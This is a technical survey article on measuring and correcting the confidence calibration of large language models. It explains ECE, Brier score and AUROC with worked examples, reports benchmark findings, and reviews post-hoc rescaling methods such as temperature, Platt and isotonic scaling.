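# Internal interventions and post-hoc corrections for calibrating model confidence

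## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A predictor is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she announced an 80% chance of rain. The idea is older than machine learning. Glenn Brier published a way to score probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Calibration matters for large language models because users must decide whether to act on an answer, check it or discard it, and they often have little to go on except how sure the model sounds.

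Models tend to sound too sure, and engineers can correct this in two ways. A post-hoc method adjusts the scores or outputs of a finished model without changing its computation. An internal intervention changes the computation by altering either the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text) or the weights (the numbers it learned in training). Most of the evidence on internal interventions dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't access the activations or weights of closed models.

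### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns the same confidence *p*, the share that are right is also *p*. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

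Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence each time, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader with time to double-check 20 answers decide which ones to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the confidence values match the actual accuracy.

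Suppose another model also gets 80 answers right, but assigns 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. A reader who distrusts every answer below 55% catches all 20 errors. The model's discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is poor, because the answers at 60% are always right and those at 50% are always wrong.

A lookup table that replaces 60% with 100% and 50% with 0% fixes the model that understates its confidence. The model that always states 80% would still give every answer the same confidence after any such replacement, so improving its discrimination requires information that its confidence score does not contain.

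### Measuring both

The standard measures require a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. The ten invented answers below are enough to calculate each measure by hand.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

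$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With one bin per row of the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.16. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.4, where the points fall below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.8, where the point lies above it.

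ECE depends on the choice of bins. Ten equal-width bins keep the 0.8 and 0.9 answers apart and give an ECE of 0.16. Five equal-width bins put them together, in a bin with an average confidence of 0.867 and an accuracy of 0.833. Underconfidence at 0.8 then cancels most of the overconfidence at 0.9, and ECE drops to 0.08 although no answer has changed. Very narrow bins inflate ECE instead, because each holds few answers. A bin with two answers can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap there by chance.

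A smoothed version, smECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, uses no bins. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over neighbouring answers, giving nearer ones more weight, and then averages the absolute values of the results across levels. The choice of measure can change how far apart two models appear. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 and an smECE of 0.115, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and 0.059, so Claude's lead was 0.017 by ECE and 0.056 by smECE.

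**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

In the table, the three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 0.8 contribute 0.04 each. At 0.4, the right answer contributes 0.36 and the three wrong answers contribute 0.16 each. These add up to 1.76, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.176, where lower is better.

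ECE has a loophole that the Brier score closes. A model could state its overall accuracy, 0.6, on all ten answers and bring ECE down to zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.24. The reason is visible when one groups answers that share the same confidence. Writing $w_g$ for the share of answers in group *g*, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_g w_g(\text{conf}_g-\text{acc}_g)^2+\sum_g w_g\,\text{acc}_g(1-\text{acc}_g)$$

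The left-hand sum is the calibration error, which is 0.026 in the example. The right-hand sum, 0.150, comes from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and changing the confidence assigned to each group cannot reduce it. Two models can therefore have similar Brier scores for different reasons. The model that always gives 80% confidence scores 0.16, all from the right-hand sum, while the model that gives 60% and 50% scores 0.178, all from the left-hand sum.

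**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s^+=s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the confidence of a right answer and $s^-$ that of a wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 ties with three right answers and outranks the other three, which yields 1.5 points. Each wrong answer at 0.4 ranks below five right answers and ties with one, which yields 5.5 points, or 16.5 for all three. AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order counts: squaring every confidence in the table would change ECE and the Brier score and leave AUROC at 0.75.

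### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model has no single confidence. Researchers extract one in several ways, and the results often disagree.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

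Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so researchers often take the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. In a multiple-choice test, they can use the probability of the answer's letter, such as B. In another variant, P(True), they show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "true".

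Verbalised confidence is the number, such as "90%", or phrase, such as "very high", that a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is available from any model, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities, and it is the kind of confidence that users see.

Confidence can be estimated from agreement among repeated samples. For example, the model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and if seven runs give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes ten times the computation of a single run, and a model that makes the same mistake on every run gets a confidence of 1.

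These readings can diverge widely for the same model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked each model for its confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge in 57 subjects. For the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, ECE was 0.11 by P(True), 0.41 by stated percentage and 0.45 by verbal phrase.

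A correction for one kind of confidence may not correct another. A post-hoc method is fitted to the errors of one particular score. If answers with a token probability of 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, but answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct only 55% of the time, an adjustment that suits the token probability is far too small for the stated confidence. Lowering the probability of the multiple-choice answer B also doesn't change the sentence "I am 95% sure" that follows it. Internal interventions can be just as narrow. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer first and rate its confidence in a separate step, and alters only the computation of the rating, so the answer's token probabilities don't change.

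Correctness is easy to judge for multiple-choice questions, short answers and code with unit tests. For an essay or a long medical explanation, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard how to define both confidence and correctness as an unsolved problem.

### The path from text to confidence

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the two families of correction act at different points along the same path.

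The model turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream at that token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller models, and each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP transforms what is already at the current position. Neither overwrites the residual stream; each adds its output to it:

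$$h \leftarrow h+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{attn}(h),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\text{MLP}(h)$$

Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much a single head or MLP contributed, and can remove or replace that contribution.

After the last layer comes the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. One consequence matters for confidence. If a component adds a large amount in a direction that the rest of the path ignores, the division shrinks everything else, and the output probabilities become flatter without any particular token gaining favour. A last matrix then converts the vector into logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

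$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates a verbalised "90" the same way as any other word.

Post-hoc methods adjust the logits, the probabilities or the finished answer. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by one number. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's last hidden state to choose a separate temperature for each token, but it is still post-hoc because it changes only the logits. Internal interventions change the model's activations before it computes the logits. Zhao and colleagues replace or shift the outputs of selected attention heads and MLPs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer,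 a technique called steering.

A third route is to train the whole model towards calibrated confidence, without first locating the components responsible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to an ECE of 0.034 over seven tasks, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning on the same data. This route requires access to the weights and a training run, and it may change the model's answers as well as its confidence.

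### How miscalibrated current models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. The available figures come from outside researchers, who mostly measure verbalised confidence and often use small sets of questions.

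ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some are nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as what the fifth word is in a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the lowest Brier score, at 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 and had the lowest ECE, at 0.053. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, came last despite being recent, with a Brier score of 0.367 and an ECE of 0.344.

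Calibration is harder on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the lowest calibration errors on a proof-completion task were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it rates no model as well calibrated.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, with three runs each. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90–100% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported confidence in that range for 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. When irrelevant documents were added, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly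 5 points for Fable 5. The sample is small. The automatic grader also tended to reject correct answers in an unexpected format ("$8.4M" for "$8.4 million"), so the real overconfidence is probably somewhat lower.

Calibration errors are much larger on questions at the edge of what models can do. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions that several leading models had already failed to answer. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and so is never smaller than ECE over the same bins. At initial publication, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites Scale AI's figures for 1 May 2026, which show calibration errors of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is real progress,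 though these models also answer far more of the questions correctly, which by itself narrows the gap.

The most extreme case also shows most clearly that a model's calibration and its discrimination can differ. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. Thirteen were excluded because they were already solved or badly posed. The model gave the remaining 87 an average probability of 0.617 and resolved 9 of them (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.093.

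AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model resolved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated in the eighties and 2 of the 42 it had rated in the fifties. Its ranking would therefore have helped someone choose which problems to attempt first, even though its confidence values were unreliable. The evidence is limited, since there were only nine successes and several of the problems shared a proof strategy. A model that selects the problems it rates highest will also tend to pick those whose chances it has overestimated, so the ECE would probably be lower on a list compiled by someone else.

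Together, these results suggest that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. The models and scoring methods differ too much between studies to estimate how much more slowly.

### What post-training does to confidence

Pre-training a language model on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning on example conversations and, usually, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training makes their calibration worse.

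Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the damage on six open models that exist in both versions. They used the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that option.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 |
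| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 |

ECE rose in all six, by 0.158 on average, while accuracy improved. Of that increase, 0.131 appeared even when the instruction-tuned models were run without the chat format, as though they were base models, and the format added another 0.027. ECE rose less for the larger model in each family. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports larger increases on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

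Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the model is judging its own answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the instruction-tuned models the same answer both as the model's own reply and as a user's suggestion, confidence averaged 0.16 to 0.27 higher for the "own" reply, depending on how they asked. Benchmark scoring is another likely cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

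Post-training can also leave a model well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* found low ECE after supervised fine-tuning. The effect of post-training also depends on how the confidence is used. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), which compared training methods for models that reason step by step before answering, found that reinforcement learning left confidence poorly calibrated before the reasoning began. Once the reasoning was complete, the same model's confidence was the best of those compared for identifying the reliable attempts.

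## Rescaling confidence scores after the fact

The easiest way to correct an overconfident model is to adjust its confidence scores without changing the model itself. An engineer collects a calibration set of questions with known answers that the model was not trained on. She runs the model on them and records each confidence and whether the answer was right. She then finds a function that turns the recorded confidences into numbers that match the model's accuracy, and applies it to the confidence of every later answer.

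The methods differ in which functions they allow. A narrow family of functions needs few labelled answers but may not contain the right correction. A broad family contains almost any correction, but the best fit may reflect accidents of the calibration set. Most methods pick the function with the lowest log loss (also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy):

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln q_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

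Here $q_i$ is the rescaled confidence and $y_i$ is the outcome, as in the Brier score. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, and a wrong answer at 60% has a loss of 0.9. With enough data, the true probabilities give the lowest loss, so minimising it improves calibration without having to choose bins. The methods also assume that later questions resemble those in the calibration set.

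### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number *T* before the softmax:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. If a model gives two options 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for calibrating neural networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the two-option version to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. It also shows that someone with only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and dividing by the sum of the results.

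Fitting *T* is easy because the log loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. At the best temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the expected loss if the rescaled probabilities were true.

The fit fails when the calibration set contains no errors, because the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, which raises every confidence to 100%. This is a risk with small samples. A model with 95% accuracy has a 21% chance of getting 30 questions in a row right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the method can only lower confidence, or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

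Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods on image and document classifiers. The table gives ECE for three of their tests. Matrix scaling multiplies the vector of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted vector.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet 110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
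| ImageNet images, ResNet 152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.048 | did not converge |
| 20 News documents, DAN 3 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.091 |

Temperature scaling did best or nearly best on most of the image data, and about as well as the other methods on text. Matrix scaling made calibration worse on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters for the 100 classes using only 5,000 calibration images. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the matrix alone would have over a billion entries. Researchers therefore usually restrict the matrix to its diagonal, a variant called vector scaling.

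### Platt scaling and beta calibration

The other methods are easiest to describe for a single confidence *p* that an answer is right. Its logit is the logarithm of the odds, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. Platt scaling fits a slope *a* and an intercept *b*, again by minimising log loss:

$$q=\sigma(az+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, with only two options, temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which *a* is 1/*T* and *b* is zero. The intercept *b* lets Platt scaling shift all the logits by the same amount, which temperature scaling cannot do.

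Beta calibration has three parameters. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, derived it from the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c,\qquad a,b\ge 0$$

When *a* equals *b*, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling. Platt scaling is a straight line on the logit scale, while beta calibration is generally a curve whose slope approaches *a* at low confidences and *b* at high ones. For example, setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.74 but barely changes one of 0.1. This suits a model that is overconfident only when its confidence is high.

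An engineer can fit beta calibration using ordinary logistic regression with ln *p* and −ln(1−*p*) as inputs. Kull and colleagues found that it beat logistic calibration on a range of older classifiers, including naive Bayes and random forests, and that it learned a function close to the identity when the scores were already calibrated. They didn't test it on language models.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

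Two further methods assume no formula for the curve. Histogram binning divides the calibration answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of right answers there:

$$q=\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m}y_i\qquad\text{for } p \text{ in bin } B_m$$

The engineer chooses the number of bins and either gives them equal widths or puts the same number of answers in each.

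Isotonic regression chooses the boundaries from the data. It finds the values that minimise squared error, on condition that they never fall as the original confidence rises:

$$\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\qquad\text{subject to } f(p)\le f(p') \text{ whenever } p\le p'$$

The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the accuracy at each confidence level. If a level has lower accuracy than the level just below it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. It repeats this until no such pair remains.

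The ten invented answers from earlier illustrate both methods. Three of the four answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right, as were both answers at 0.8 and one of the four at 0.4. Isotonic regression maps 0.4 to 0.25. Because accuracy was lower at 0.9 than at 0.8, it merges those two levels and maps both to 5/6, or 0.83. Histogram binning with a bin for each level maps 0.4 to 0.25, 0.8 to 1.00, and 0.9 to 0.75. It therefore ranks answers that had 0.8 above answers that had 0.9, based on just two answers that happened to be right.

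### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Applying a strictly increasing function to a single confidence score cannot change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. This holds for Platt scaling with a positive slope, beta calibration with *a* and *b* nonnegative and not both zero, and temperature scaling with two options. A reader who has time to check the 20 least certain answers will check the same 20 before and after rescaling, which only gives her a better estimate of how many of them are wrong.

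Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. In the example, this raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 because the wrong answer at 0.9 no longer outranks the two right answers at 0.8. On new questions, such ties can raise or lower AUROC, and they may erase real distinctions. Histogram binning also creates ties, and it can reverse the order of scores because it doesn't require higher bins to have higher corrected scores.

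Temperature scaling divides all the logits for a question by the same positive number. This keeps their order, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same. But when questions have more than two options, the order of confidence *between* questions can change. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and those of another 0.64, 0.34, 0.01 and 0.01. The model is more confident in its first answer, but at a temperature of 2 the top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.51, and the order reverses. The first answer loses more probability because it has three plausible alternatives, while the second has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

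Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear method guaranteed to preserve the model's top answer. If multiplying the logits by a matrix and adding a vector preserves the top answer for every possible set of logits, the resulting probabilities are those of temperature scaling at some temperature. A more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some answers. This may help explain why temperature scaling, with one parameter, is so often competitive with methods that have thousands, although Mattei and Loureiro regard its success as an open question.

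### Where temperature fails

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time. The logit of 0.9 is 2.197, so a temperature *T* gives a confidence of

$$q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.197}{T}\right)$$

As *T* grows, the fraction approaches zero and *q* approaches 0.5. No positive temperature brings *q* below 0.5. In the limit, every answer has the same confidence and the remaining error is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The log loss is lowest when 1/*T* is about −0.63, but temperature scaling excludes negative values because they would reverse the model's ranking.

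Platt scaling can make the correction. The logit of 0.2 is −1.386, so with a slope of 1 the intercept must be −1.386 − 2.197 = −3.583:

$$\sigma(2.197-3.583)=\sigma(-1.386)=0.20$$

The same intercept would turn 99% into 73% and 50% into 3%. Whether those values are right depends on the other answers in the calibration set, so Platt scaling fits the slope and intercept together.

The 50% floor applies to a single confidence that an answer is right, such as a stated percentage or P(True). With *K* options, temperature scaling flattens the probabilities towards 1/*K*, so the floor on a four-option question is 25%, only five percentage points above the accuracy in this example. Temperature scaling is therefore least suitable for verbalised confidence on hard questions, where models often output 90% confidence and are wrong most of the time.

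Platt scaling, like every function of a single score, cannot apply different corrections to questions with the same score. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on both law and geography questions, but is right on 20% of the law questions and 90% of the geography questions. The function must map 90% to one number, and if the calibration set contains equally many questions of each kind, the best number is 55%. The model is then calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is 35 percentage points too high on law and 35 points too low on geography. Correcting both errors requires information about the question beyond its score.

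### Temperatures that depend on the input

Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS) takes that information from the model's last hidden states. Xie and colleagues trained a small network, a single transformer layer, that maps these states to a number $\tau_t$ for each token position. ATS then multiplies the logits at that position by $e^{\tau_t}$, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $e^{-\tau_t}$. The top token never changes, but two tokens with equal probability can receive different corrections.

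Xie and colleagues also changed the loss. They used ordinary log loss where the model's top token matched the reference text and trained the probabilities towards a uniform distribution where it didn't, so a wrong prediction always pushes confidence down. They fitted the network to general instruction-following data and tested it on other tasks. The table shows ECE for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

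| Benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

These gains are large, but ATS used both the extra network and the new loss, while the single temperature was fitted with ordinary log loss. With other losses, the ATS network's ECE on MMLU was 0.149 or higher, so the new loss accounts for part of the improvement. On TriviaQA, a single temperature gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 a better Brier score than ATS did, 0.185 against 0.200.

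Thermometer predicts one temperature for a whole task and needs no labelled answers from that task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network ψ on many labelled tasks. It turns the model's internal features φ(*x*) for a prompt *x* into a temperature. For a new task, the method averages its output over *N* unlabelled prompts:

$$T_*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr)$$

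In their main test, Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, used it to predict a temperature for the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Average ECE for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fell from 0.260 to 0.078, and ECE improved in every subject. A single temperature fitted to the other 56 subjects gave an average of 0.119. A temperature fitted to the test subject's own labels, which Thermometer did not have, gave 0.062.

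Thermometer's advantage was smaller on more varied material. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual language tasks, the difference between Thermometer and a single shared temperature for the same model was within noise. On questions with free-form answers, Shen and colleagues calibrated P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is correct. ECE was 0.127 without correction, 0.071 with a shared temperature and 0.065 with Thermometer. The temperatures Thermometer predicted from the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

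When Shen and colleagues gave each question its own temperature instead of the task average, calibration became slightly worse. A hidden state may contain too little information about how wrong the model is on one question, and averaging over the task reduces the noise.

### One temperature for semantic confidence

For free-form answers, researchers often want confidence in a meaning rather than a particular wording. To estimate this semantic confidence, they sample several answers to the same question and use a second model to group those that mean the same thing. The confidence in a meaning is the share of answers in its group. Some versions also weight each answer by its probability.

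Temperature has a different role here because it changes which answers the model samples. Mattei and Loureiro show that lowering it can make the whole text *less* predictable. In their two-token example, one choice of first token makes the second nearly a coin toss, while the other makes the second almost certain. Lowering the temperature can have this effect by making the model favour the first choice. The effect of token-level temperature on semantic confidence should therefore be measured.

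In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) did so for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a single temperature, a diagonal version of Platt scaling, and ATS to the same calibration data, and drew ten answers per question. The table gives adaptive calibration error (ACE), which is ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin. It covers the simplest version of semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that fall in the group.

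| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | One fitted temperature | Diagonal Platt | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
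| Ministral 8B, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |

A single fitted temperature beat both elaborate methods in all six cases, but it did not win under every definition of semantic confidence. When semantic confidence was the product of the probabilities of the answers in a group, Llama's ACE on TriviaQA was 0.104 with the fitted temperature and 0.078 with diagonal Platt scaling.

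Discrimination also improved, which would be impossible if temperature only rescaled a fixed set of two-way scores. On SQuAD, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.726, though its ACE worsened slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. Different samples produce different groups, and Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from the largest or most probable group, so the answers could change too.

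This result does not overturn the earlier one for ATS, because the measurements aren't comparable. Xie and colleagues measured ECE on token-probability confidence and state that they did not test semantic uncertainty, while Lamb and colleagues measured ACE on groups of sampled answers. The calibration data also differed. Xie and colleagues used general instructions unrelated to the test questions, while Lamb and colleagues fitted every method to about 60,000 examples from the benchmark being tested. The newer comparison is fairer in one respect, because it tried both losses with every method.

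The two groups also disagree about why their preferred method works. Most words in an answer are filler, such as "the" or "is", and only a few carry the fact in question. Xie and colleagues argue that filler dominates the fit of a single temperature and leaves the model overconfident on the important words, so each token needs its own temperature. Lamb and colleagues argue that a flexible method ends up fitting the filler, and that a single temperature is safer because it can't. Both effects are plausible, and testing token-probability and semantic confidence on the same models with the same calibration data would show which matters more for each kind of confidence.

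### How many labelled answers each method needs

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, derived how the number of labelled examples needed grows as the target calibration error, ε, shrinks. Scaling methods need a number proportional to 1/ε² if the chosen family of functions contains a good correction. Histogram binning with *B* bins needs a number proportional to *B*/ε² because it estimates each bin separately. If the constants were all 1, reaching an error of 0.05 with ten bins would take 4,000 examples, compared with 400 for scaling. The real constants depend on the problem, so only the ratio is informative.

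Binning needs many labeled answers because the accuracy estimate in each bin is noisy. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of 0.057. Spreading 500 labels evenly over ten bins would leave typical errors of about that size in every bin. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 1,600 answers per bin.

Isotonic regression has no fixed number of bins, but it can also fit noise, and Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it tends to overfit on smaller datasets. Temperature scaling, by contrast, can be useful with only a few dozen labels. On MMLU, Shen and colleagues found that a fitted temperature was worse than Thermometer's prediction only when it was fitted to fewer than about 30 labelled answers. Lamb and colleagues used 60,000 examples, far more than one parameter should need, though their study doesn't establish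 how few would have been enough.

### Checking that the correction worked

After temperature, Platt or beta scaling, ECE measured on fresh questions tends to understate the calibration error. These methods can output any number between 0 and 1, so almost no two answers share the same confidence, and the accuracy at each exact value is unknown. ECE therefore groups answers with similar confidence into bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, as in the earlier example with five bins.

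Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping outputs into bins can never raise the measured calibration error and can lower it greatly. For any set of bins, they construct an artificial case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found the problem in practice. They applied Platt scaling to VGG16, an image classifier, using 20,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 25,000 others. The measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Their measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, but the proof also covers ECE.

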